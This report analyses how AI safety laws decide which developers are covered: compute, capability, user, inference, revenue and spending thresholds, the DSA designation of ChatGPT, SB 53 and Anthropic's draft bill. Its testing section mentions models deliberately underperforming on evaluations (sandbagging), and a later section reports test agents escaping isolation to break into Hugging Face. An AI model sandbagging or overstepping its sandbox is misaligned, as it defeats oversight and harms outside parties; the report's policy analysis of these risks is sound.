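A rule could compare a model's performance with that of its rivals instead of measuring what went into the model. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

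A definition like this keeps working when methods improve, because a model that matches the leaders with a tenth of the compute still counts. The definition could even cover models small enough to run on a personal computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year, including through open models of that size. A compute threshold would probably miss these models, because by the standard formula a dense model with 30 billion parameters would need more than 55 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

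The EU AI Act contains a relative standard, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this standard as one that changes as the most advanced models change. They argue that the Act would have named a date if legislators had meant the best models on that date. On this reading, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also have to change to keep matching the definition.

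A moving standard can also exempt models that are still dangerous. Suppose the best model scores 150 on some index and the best a year earlier scored 135, so every model above 135 is covered. If progress then slows and the best score a year later is only 152, the cut-off rises to 150. A model that scores 145 is no longer covered, although it is no safer than before and fairly close to the leaders. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems covered.

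Hooker would instead rank each year's models on an index that combines several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%. With 200 models, that means 10 to 20 inspections, so an agency could plan its staffing. The index could include tests for the risks that worry the government most, and officials could rank specialised models separately. But whether a model was examined would depend partly on how many weak models other companies released that year. The rule would also select the same share of models even in a year when none was dangerous.

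Both kinds of relative definition make planning difficult, because a developer can calculate its compute in advance but can't know what rivals will release or exactly how well its own model will perform. Brundage and colleagues offer their definition mainly for research and policy discussion. They accept that an imperfect proxy is often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why laws use compute, revenue and spending.

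### Testing for dangerous abilities directly

A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid the first two links in the chain from compute to danger. If legislators are worried about biological weapons, testing whether a model helps people make them addresses that concern much more directly than counting operations. The last link would remain, because the harm still depends on who uses the model and what defences exist.

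Such a test is harder to use for deciding who must test, because a developer would have to run a demanding evaluation to find out whether the law required one. Suppose 200 companies each release a model and a thorough evaluation costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $100 million. If a compute threshold selected only 20 for testing, the cost would fall to $10 million, but the threshold might miss a dangerous model.

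There may not be enough evaluators to test everyone. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

Test results are also available only once there is a model to test, so a security duty triggered by them would leave the model less protected during training. Capability forecasts have so far been unreliable.

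Even after a model is trained, competent testers may disagree about what it can do. Pistillo and colleagues explain that a model's score can change because of small differences in wording or because the test questions were in its training data. Mathematics alone has several competing benchmarks. Testing whether a model could help with biological weapons is harder still, since it requires rare expertise and may involve secret information. A good result shows that a model has an ability, but a poor one does not prove that it lacks the ability, because better prompts or further training may bring it out later.

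Attaching legal duties to a test score would make the score less trustworthy, since a developer could train its model to do badly or choose the tests most likely to give a low result. Some models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Outsiders would need much deeper access to detect this than to check a compute total.

Effective compute is meant to combine the two approaches by adjusting training compute for better methods. If a new method needs half as many operations to reach the same performance, a run of 5 × 10^24 operations counts as 10^25. The adjustment depends on which performance measure the regulator chooses. Loss is a poor guide to practical abilities, and using a capability benchmark brings back most of the problems with testing. Heim and Koessler think companies can use effective compute internally but advise regulators against it for now. They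 consider direct estimates of risk the ideal basis for decisions about safeguards, but think these estimates are still too immature to determine those decisions.

Capability tests are more useful for adding models that a compute threshold has missed. Once a developer publishes a model for download, a regulator or university can test it without the developer's help, and strong results could support designation under the EU AI Act. By then, though, other people may have copies that nobody can recall. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that open models may need a lower compute threshold for at least some duties.

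## Could the number of users or the amount of use set the line?

A model's training compute is the same whether ten people use it or a hundred million. Some harms depend heavily on how many people use the model, so a few laws count users or customers. The most developed of these laws is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the European Commission placed in the Act's most heavily regulated class.

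### How the Digital Services Act counts

Article 33 of the Act, in the text from the Council of the EU, sets the threshold at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. If the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission must reset the threshold to a tenth of the new population, rounded to the nearest million. A 5% rise, about 22 million people, would move the threshold to 47 million. The European Commission's *The application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) reviewed the threshold and found that the population had grown by only 2.7 million, too little to change it.

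A service that crosses the threshold takes on the heavier duties only after the Commission designates it individually. Platforms and search engines must publish their EU user numbers every six months. The Commission can use the published number, ask for more information or rely on other evidence. If it goes beyond the published number, it must give the company ten working days to respond. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company of its decision.

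The Commission ends a designation only after the service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year. This keeps services near the threshold from moving in and out of the class. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, had reported 46.6 million users, just above the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

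At least once a year, a designated service must assess the risks it creates, including those to elections, public health and children, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It must also pay for an annual outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue. A company with few employees has the same duties if its service has enough users, because the threshold depends only on reach.

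User counts are also easier to dispute than they seem. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a dispute over Stripchat, a website whose owner, Technius, reported about 31 million users. Technius had removed duplicate visits from people with several devices, then cut the total by 49% to exclude visitors who looked at one page and left. The Commission replied that the first step had already excluded most of those visitors, and designated the site based on a figure of about 62 million. Technius later recalculated the total as about 37 million.

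Two of the three figures are below the threshold and one is well above it, although all three describe the same site over the same months. The Commission can prescribe a counting method but never has. In October 2026 the EU's General Court still upheld the designation, ruling that the lack of an official method did not make the law too uncertain. The figures for Stripchat differ by a factor of two, whereas the Commission expects estimates of training compute to be accurate to within 30%.

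### How ChatGPT came to be covered

The EU user count that OpenAI publishes under the Digital Services Act covers only ChatGPT's web search feature. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported the first two figures below, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
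|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

OpenAI published its figure of 120.4 million monthly users on 22 October 2025. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* called designation hypothetical at that point, because ChatGPT was not strictly a search service. In April 2026 the European Commission was still assessing the matter, and a spokesman said it had to judge language models "case-by-case" (Williams and Meijer, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*). The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the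 deadline for compliance.

More than 14 months therefore passed between the first published figure above the threshold and the start of the duties. The user count was nearly three times the threshold, so most of the delay seems to have come from deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is. According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026), the Commission decided that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer queries by searching the web. Any law with a user threshold also has to settle which kinds of service the threshold applies to.

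It is not entirely clear how much of ChatGPT the duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations never search the web. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess, but the Commission has not ruled on this. An AI model that could not search the web might fall outside the Act however many people used it.

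### Business customers and lower thresholds

The EU AI Act also includes reach among the Annex XIII criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold. One criterion is high market impact, which is presumed at 10,000 registered business users. Another is the number of registered individual users, for which the Act sets no figure.

Counting the businesses that use a model takes account of indirect use. If 10,000 companies build a model into their products and each has 5,000 customers, the model reaches 50 million people, even if none of them has an account with its developer. A fault in the model would affect all those products at once. But a registered business may be a bank or a freelancer, and a threshold of 10,000 businesses is low for the largest developers. OpenAI had more than 9 million paid business accounts worldwide in February 2026, according to the Russian trade site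 Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026).

California's AI Transparency Act sets its threshold at one million monthly visitors or users. It applies to companies that build generative AI systems that the public can use in California. They must offer a free tool for detecting images, video and audio made by their systems, and must embed hidden marks in that material. The Act aims to stop people mistaking AI output for real recordings, and a system with more users is likely to spread more of that output. These duties are also much lighter than yearly audits and risk assessments, so it matters less if the threshold covers some harmless companies.

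### Which harms grow with the number of users?

Suppose a chatbot wrongly answers one in every 10,000 questions about how to vote, and each user asks one such question. It would mislead 4,500 people if it had 45 million users, but only ten if it had 100,000. The number of people affected rises in proportion to use, so a user threshold covers the services where the same error rate does the most damage.

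Large platforms have begun to report harms of this kind. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Google's latest assessment had added the risks of people turning to AI when thinking about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. A single case can be grave, but the total harm still depends largely on how many people use the product.

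Help with a biological weapon works differently, because one capable user could be enough. The number of users still has some effect. Suppose one user in 10 million has both the intention and the skill to misuse a model. If users were a random sample of the population, the chance of having at least one such person among n users would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^n.

This is about 10% for a million users and about 99% for 45 million. But people who plan attacks don't choose their tools at random. Those who need a very capable model will look for one, and may prefer a little-known service with weak safeguards. A regulator that waited until a service had 45 million users would probably inspect the wrong companies.

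Among the leading developers, user numbers also have little to do with how capable the models are. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Become Fastest App To Reach 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026) cites estimates from the research company Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's Claude had 56 million. Claude would have reached the EU threshold only if about 80% of its users were in the EU, even though Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world.

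### An attack with no users

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer by themselves. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 had taken part.

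No member of the public was using these agents, so a law that applied safety duties only to AI systems with at least 45 million users would not have covered this system, even if the threshold had been lowered to one user.

A threshold based on the developer's total users would have covered OpenAI, but only because ChatGPT is popular. It would have missed a laboratory with equally capable agents and no public product, and some research laboratories are like this. The law would also have had to impose duties on internal testing. The Digital Services Act mostly concerns the service that people in the EU use, so its risk assessments would probably not cover an evaluation like this one.

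California's SB 53 comes closer because it requires large frontier developers to report the risks from using their own models internally. The law identifies these developers by training compute and revenue, neither of which falls to zero when a model has no customers.

### Open models and new products

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run a copy. The developer can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with millions of customers, and the same person may download the model ten times. Users also pass copies to each other without the developer's knowledge.

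A regulator could instead ask the companies that host the model to count their users. Suppose five companies each offer the same open model to 10 million people in the EU. Together they might reach 50 million people, but no single company would reach 45 million. Somebody would have to add up the figures without double-counting people who use more than one service. The total would still leave out copies on private computers. The AI Act's business criterion has a similar gap, because people who download a model from a public website need not be registered with its developer.

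A threshold based on users can take effect too late for a new product. Temu, an online marketplace, opened in the EU in April 2023. The Commission designated it about a year later, and by October 2024 it had 93.7 million monthly users. The Commission's review cites this as proof that the process is fast. That may be fast enough for a marketplace, where the Commission can order improvements that benefit later customers, but it would be too slow for a model that could be stolen in its first week, or for an open model that nobody can withdraw after release.

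One remedy is to set the threshold by the expected number of users, much as contracting officers use a contract's expected value. A recital in the AI Act suggests that thresholds could take into account how a developer will market a model or how many users it may affect. The forecast would be easy for OpenAI, which can add a new model to a product that hundreds of millions of people already use. A start-up with a new app could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and would have an incentive to guess low to stay under the threshold.

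The Digital Services Act handles new features better than new services. Once the Commission has designated a service, the provider must carry out a risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the service's risks. This duty will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Because designation depends on past user numbers, the duty works well for established products but doesn't cover a newcomer's first release.

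### Inference compute as a trigger

A threshold based on inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, could cover internal as well as public use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and a voluntary UK code, and found that none attached a duty to inference compute. South Korea's law and the three state laws, which the comparison leaves out, also rely on training compute. The closest proposal is the November 2026 recommendation that California require developers to disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development, since much of that power would be used to run models.

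Ansari looks beyond training mainly because a developer can substitute compute used to run a model for compute used to train it. An ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. He presents these figures as a possibility and did not measure them. If he is right, a developer could stay below every current legal threshold and still offer that ability to anyone who pays for the extra running time.

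To turn this into a threshold, a regulator would have to choose between total inference compute and the amount per task. The total follows from the forward pass in the training formula:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The dense 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. If 100 million people use 1,000 tokens a day each, the service performs 8 × 10^22 operations a day. Over a year that is 2.9 × 10^25, or about four-fifths of the 3.6 × 10^25 it took to train the model.

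Suppose 1,200 agents run on the same model for three days and each processes a million tokens a day. Together they use 2.9 × 10^21 operations, less than 4% of what the chat service uses in a single day. The token counts are invented for illustration. A threshold low enough to cover the agents would also cover a chat service with 1.2 million users. Total inference compute, like a user count, mostly measures popularity, so it is a poor guide to danger.

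Inference compute can also fall while just as many people depend on the service. If the developer moves its customers to a 30-billion-parameter model that writes equally long answers, inference compute drops by more than 90%.

Compute per task is closer to Ansari's concern. A regulator could look more closely at systems that use, say, a thousand times the usual amount of compute on one problem. But the rule would need a definition of a task, and a customer could divide a large problem into a hundred smaller ones, or spread it over many accounts, so that no single request looked unusual.

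Cloud companies could help collect the figures, since they already bill for this work. Researchers have proposed that these companies check the identity of customers who rent enough chips for a large training run. Ansari notes that this is harder for inference. Training involves a few big customers with long jobs, while inference involves a vast number of small requests, many of them automatic. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude much more on users' privacy.

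Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how models run, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. A second reviewer rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating as Ansari on five. The ratings cover whether the technology exists, not whether it is reliable enough for regulation. Ansari also found that the technology's readiness depends on the operator cooperating. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a state-level operator determined to evade it, and they largely cannot reach people who run open models on their own computers.

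### What could correspond to 120 days?

The US procurement rule exempts contracts shorter than 120 days because a new compliance programme would come too late to be useful. The AI safety laws in the EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent exemption, and none of them determines who has duties by how long a model has been on sale or how long an agent runs.

Time on the market is the most literal parallel. A law could exempt models offered for less than 120 days, such as in a short public trial, from a full audit. This would save some work on short-lived models. But developers usually replace a model with a similar one, and could avoid the audit by releasing a slightly different version every 119 days. To prevent this, the law would have to treat successive versions as one product, as the Commission does when it adds later training to a model's compute total.

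A more basic objection to a minimum duration is that a dangerous model can do its worst damage on the first day, whereas a contractor's opportunity to overcharge the government generally grows as the work goes on. If the developer has published the parameters, withdrawing the model after a month doesn't end its use. A minimum duration can already leave out risky emergency contracts because they are short, and the gap would be wider for AI.

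Time is more useful for deciding when duties begin. The Digital Services Act gives a company four months between notification and compliance, which allows it to prepare without exempting it. Platforms that cease to be small businesses also get a year before some duties apply, unless they are already very large. Delays like these suit audits and published reports, but they make less sense for protection against theft, which a developer needs as soon as it has something worth stealing.

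The other candidate is how long an agent runs without a person checking its work. A longer period would indicate more risk, because mistakes can accumulate with nobody there to stop them. A running-time threshold would resemble the 120-day test, but that test has a different purpose, so the threshold would be a new proxy for danger.

The length of time an agent runs without human input would be a rough threshold. OpenAI's Dots agent, which Sostav describes, can track the prices of goods, a job that might take weeks and harm nobody, while an agent with access to a company's passwords could do serious damage in minutes. Developers could also reset the count by having an employee click "continue" every hour without reading anything. A thousand agents that run for one hour each do about as much work as one agent that runs for six weeks.

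A better version would add up the hours of all the agents working together and count only agents that can act on outside systems. The duty above the threshold could be modest, such as live monitoring and a tested way to shut the agents down. A rule that included internal tests would probably have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which a user threshold could not have covered. The regulator would still depend on the developer's logs to know how long the agents had run and whether anyone had actually monitored them.

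## What happens when small firms are exempt?

An exemption for small firms gives a growing firm a reason to stop growing. If many firms respond that way, an unusually large number end up just below the threshold, which economists call bunching. AI safety laws are too new and cover too few companies for anyone to have measured this, so the best evidence comes from labour law and stock-market regulation.

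### Firms that stay just below the line

French labour law adds many duties once a firm has 50 employees. For example, the firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and follow a special procedure for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties using records of French firms from 1995 to 2007.

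Their method relies on the fact that the number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The French data had too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above, and the line was lower for all the larger firms. The economists attributed the pile-up to firms that would otherwise have hired a few more people, and the lower line to firms well above 50 that hired less because each worker cost them more. They used the size of these gaps to work out how much firms would give up to avoid the duties.

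"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" studies French labour laws that apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. It estimates that the laws cost those firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP if wages adjusted as slowly as they do in France, and 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained because they were exempt and could hire at lower wages.

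On their own, these figures are not good evidence against exemptions, because they measure the cost of the duties and the threshold together. Extending the duties to every firm would remove the bunching but add a great deal of compliance work. The figures also don't show whether works councils and safety committees are worth having. Some of the bunching may reflect firms under-reporting their size rather than limiting it. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), of the French statistics office INSEE, found a much weaker break at 50 employees in social-security records than in tax returns.

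Many US disclosure and audit rules apply only to companies whose public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, exceeds a set amount. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu compared the number of companies near several such thresholds, introduced between 1992 and 2012, with the number they would expect if the rules had no effect. They found that companies clustered below the thresholds. From the value that companies gave up by staying there, they estimated that the rules cost the median public company a total of about 4% of its market value.

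An earlier study by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) suggests how companies stay below a threshold. Firms with a public float under $75 million, the level at which an outside auditor had to examine a company's financial controls, invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which keeps the float down. Some of that is a real loss, because the companies pass up projects they would otherwise have carried out. But Ewens and colleagues also found that regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of US public companies, so a measurable distortion need not have large consequences.

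### Silicon Valley Bank

A size threshold can also leave out a firm that turns out to be dangerous. In 2018, Congress raised the level at which US banks automatically face the Federal Reserve's stricter rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Fed could still apply those rules to banks with more than $100 billion, but in 2019 it chose a lighter version for most of them. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later. In March 2023 its customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The federal deposit insurer initially estimated its loss at about $20 billion.

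The Fed published a review of its supervision of the bank that April. In it, the Fed first blamed the bank's managers and directors for failing to manage basic risks from rising interest rates and fast withdrawals. It then blamed its own supervisors, who were slow to see how serious the problems were and to force the bank to fix them. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

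The review concluded that the lighter rules had also contributed by lowering standards and, together with a change in the Fed's attitude, making supervisors less assertive. Under the older rules, the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. It would also have faced the Fed's stress tests earlier. The review said the older rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, but did not claim they would have saved it.

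The bank was in a lighter tier and had supervisors throughout, although people often cite it as an example of what happens when a firm is exempt. The supervisors had found many of the problems but did not act on them quickly enough. The size threshold, which was based on total assets, also measured the wrong thing. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and total assets did not reflect that risk.

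### From $100 million to $500 million in California

In July 2025, a committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million for California's SB 53. The threshold was meant to protect smaller start-ups, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains. The bill then had only one tier, so a frontier laboratory with revenue of $90 million would have had no duties under it.

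Under the July version of the bill, if the state's attorney general found that less well-resourced developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to send the legislature a plan for dealing with it, but could not extend the duties to those developers without a new law.

By September the threshold was $500 million. According to the later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this was one of several changes made in response to opponents, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered.

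The final law raised the threshold for the full duties but also created a lighter tier, so more companies ended up with some duty and fewer with the full duties. The laboratory with $90 million in revenue went from having no duties to having to publish basic reports on its models and report serious incidents. A laboratory with $300 million went from the full duties to the same lighter ones.

### The dispute over a threshold of 10^25

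In October 2025, just after Anthropic supported SB 53, David Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, meant that Anthropic was promoting rules that would hurt its smaller competitors more than itself. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

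A year later, Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked with a reported threshold of 10^25 operations. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, wrote on 17 October 2026 that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that the cost would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

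Sacks has a point about the compute figure. Leading developers don't publish their compute totals, so 10^27 is hard to confirm, but 10^25 is certainly far below the frontier by now. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, renting chips for a 10^25 training run costs about $7 million, an amount many start-ups could raise. Anthropic itself had called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53.

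However, the framework that Anthropic (2026) released in June would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and also meets one of two financial tests. It must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $7 million training run would be far below both amounts.

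That answers Sacks only if the bill has the same tests. CNA reported that Anthropic said the bill represents the framework's proposals, and *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, relies on the framework to explain who would be covered. Neither quotes a definition from the bill. The two reports of Sacks's argument don't mention a revenue or spending test. If the bill has one, his claim about start-ups is mostly wrong today. His "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because training gets cheaper every year and an inflation adjustment does not keep up with an industry growing this fast. A software company that reaches $500 million in AI revenue and trains a fairly ordinary model would be covered.

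Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered the general accusation in August, saying that the company tries to write proposals that slow down the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training budget (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). This reply is reasonable for small companies, but less so for a mid-sized rival just above the threshold. A programme costing $2 million a year would take 0.33% of revenue at a company earning $600 million, compared with 0.003% at Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual pace of about $65 billion.

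Most of the other criticism came from people who thought the bill was too weak. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad", one of many reactions collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, then promised changes. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, says these would include the wording on state laws and another look at the risk thresholds. Those thresholds, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, determine when a court could halt a model and don't affect which companies are covered. Cimino's reply, quoted at length in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, lists four criticisms, none of them about the 10^25 line.

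### What would compliance cost?

Sacks's argument depends on compliance being expensive for a small developer, and there are few estimates of the cost. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute published one in 2025 in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* He gave several AI chatbots the text of New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, and used them to estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000.

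This estimate is weak because it came from chatbots rather than companies with records of their spending, and because New York has since rewritten the law. It also excludes outside audits like those Illinois will require. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated a similar cost for a different duty. They put the cost of setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI products at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none. Neither figure covers the most expensive parts of a serious safety programme, such as specialist tests for biological risks or protection against foreign intelligence services.

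Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that compliance with the Illinois law can't be very onerous, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. But they would probably also endorse it if Sacks were right, because large companies would happily accept a cost that hurts their rivals more. Their endorsement is weak evidence of what a company with 40 employees would have to pay.

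Training a model with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, costs about $70 million in compute at Heim and Koessler's prices. The rough figure of $562,000 for paperwork is 0.8% of that, but 8% of the compute cost of a model trained with 10^25 operations. The case for protecting small developers from the paperwork is therefore fairly weak at California's threshold and much stronger at 10^25, which is presumably why Anthropic pairs the lower threshold with a financial test.

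By the same numbers, bunching at a revenue threshold would probably be modest. If the heavier duties cost $2 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, it would give up at most $10 million of revenue to avoid them. Only companies that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $510 million therefore have a reason to hold back. A company whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in less than two weeks, whereas French firms could stay near 50 employees for years. Developers can more easily stay below a compute threshold, since they decide how long to train and can stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations with little loss.

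For a revenue threshold in AI, then, a missed risk looks like a bigger problem than bunching.

### A rich laboratory with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence is the usual example. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company to build very advanced AI without selling products along the way. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong, puts its valuation at $32 billion and notes that its website has about 320 words. Nobody outside the company knows whether it has trained a frontier model, but it could clearly afford to.

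The Great American AI Act, the draft from which the federal FRONTIER Act grew, would not have covered a company like this. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft added a revenue threshold for all frontier developers, which the state laws do not have. The FRONTIER Act only partly closes this gap, although the LessWrong post, which called it the "Ilya loophole", credits the Act with closing it. The laboratory would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but without sales it would stay in the bill's lowest tier however much it spent.

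Three invented developers show how much depends on the choice of test. Their finances are the same every year.

* The laboratory has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year on AI and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.
* The start-up earns $40 million, spends $60 million on AI and has trained a model with 2 × 10^25.
* The software group earns $3 billion, of which $200 million comes from AI. It spends $300 million on AI and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26.

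| Test | Laboratory | Start-up | Software group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations alone | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Anthropic's June framework | Full duties | None | None |
| SB 53 with the $100 million line of July 2025 | None | None | Full duties |
| SB 53 as passed | Light duties | None | Full duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Light duties | None | Light duties |
| $1 billion a year in AI spending alone | Full duties | None | None |

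Sacks's objection fits the first row, the only one that covers the start-up. The laboratory probably does the most dangerous research of the three, but it avoids the full duties under both versions of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act because all of them require revenue.

California's light duties may also have very little effect on such a laboratory. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and this laboratory may not release one for years. Until then, its main duty would be to report serious incidents, and the state's civil penalty for failing to do so does not apply to developers of its size.

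### Revenue, spending and ownership

Revenue is popular with legislators because companies already calculate it and auditors often check it. It is a fair measure of who can pay for compliance out of sales, but it leaves out money from investors, who have financed most of the leading AI laboratories for years. Total revenue also overstates the AI business of a large company that does only a little AI work, like the software group. Counting only revenue from AI, as Anthropic proposes, would fix this but create disputes over what to count. If a search engine uses a language model to write some of its answers, somebody has to decide how much of the advertising income comes from AI.

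Spending on AI research tracks the regulated activity more closely. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known case for this measure in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025. They proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI, rather than particular models or uses, and suggested identifying those companies by their spending on AI research and development. Governments already supervise banks and insurers as whole firms instead of approving each loan or policy.

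The argument for regulating the company is strongest for risks such as poor security, stolen research and badly supervised internal agents, which come from the organisation rather than from one released model. A company-wide duty would also continue to apply if training methods changed, which is useful because a developer's best model may take less compute to train than its predecessor. Exempting smaller firms would let them train any model they liked without hiring a compliance department.

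A spending test doesn't account for efficiency. A laboratory that found a way to build the same model for a tenth of the money would no longer be covered, even though it would be no safer. The test might also cover a car maker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software but has no general-purpose model. These are good reasons to combine spending with a compute threshold, as Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act both do.

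Accounting rules can determine whether a firm is exempt. A draft statute by Ball measures AI research spending by what a company recognises under US accounting standards. The FRONTIER Act counts spending regardless of how the company books it, according to the LessWrong post. If a laboratory bought $3 billion of chips and spread the cost over five years in its accounts, a test based on yearly expenses would count $600 million a year, which is under a $1 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act would count the full $3 billion at once.

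Any financial test also needs a rule on ownership, or a large company could avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. California counts all companies under common control together. Ball's draft defines control to include owning at least 25% of the votes. Under that definition, a start-up that sold a 30% voting stake to a large technology company would count as part of that company's group. California's law would probably treat the start-up as independent unless the investor could actually direct it. The 25% rule is easier to apply and harder to get around, but it could link two unrelated start-ups that share an investor. It might also discourage young companies from taking money from the investors who can best afford to fund them.

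### Full exemption or a lighter tier

Anthropic's framework has a single set of duties, so a developer below its financial tests has none. That seems right for the start-up in the table but harder to justify for the software group. The group's model was trained with well over 10^26 operations, and it would have to publish a safety framework in California today. If Congress passed a law with these tests that also overrode state disclosure rules, as the leaked bill would, the group could have no such duty anywhere in the United States.

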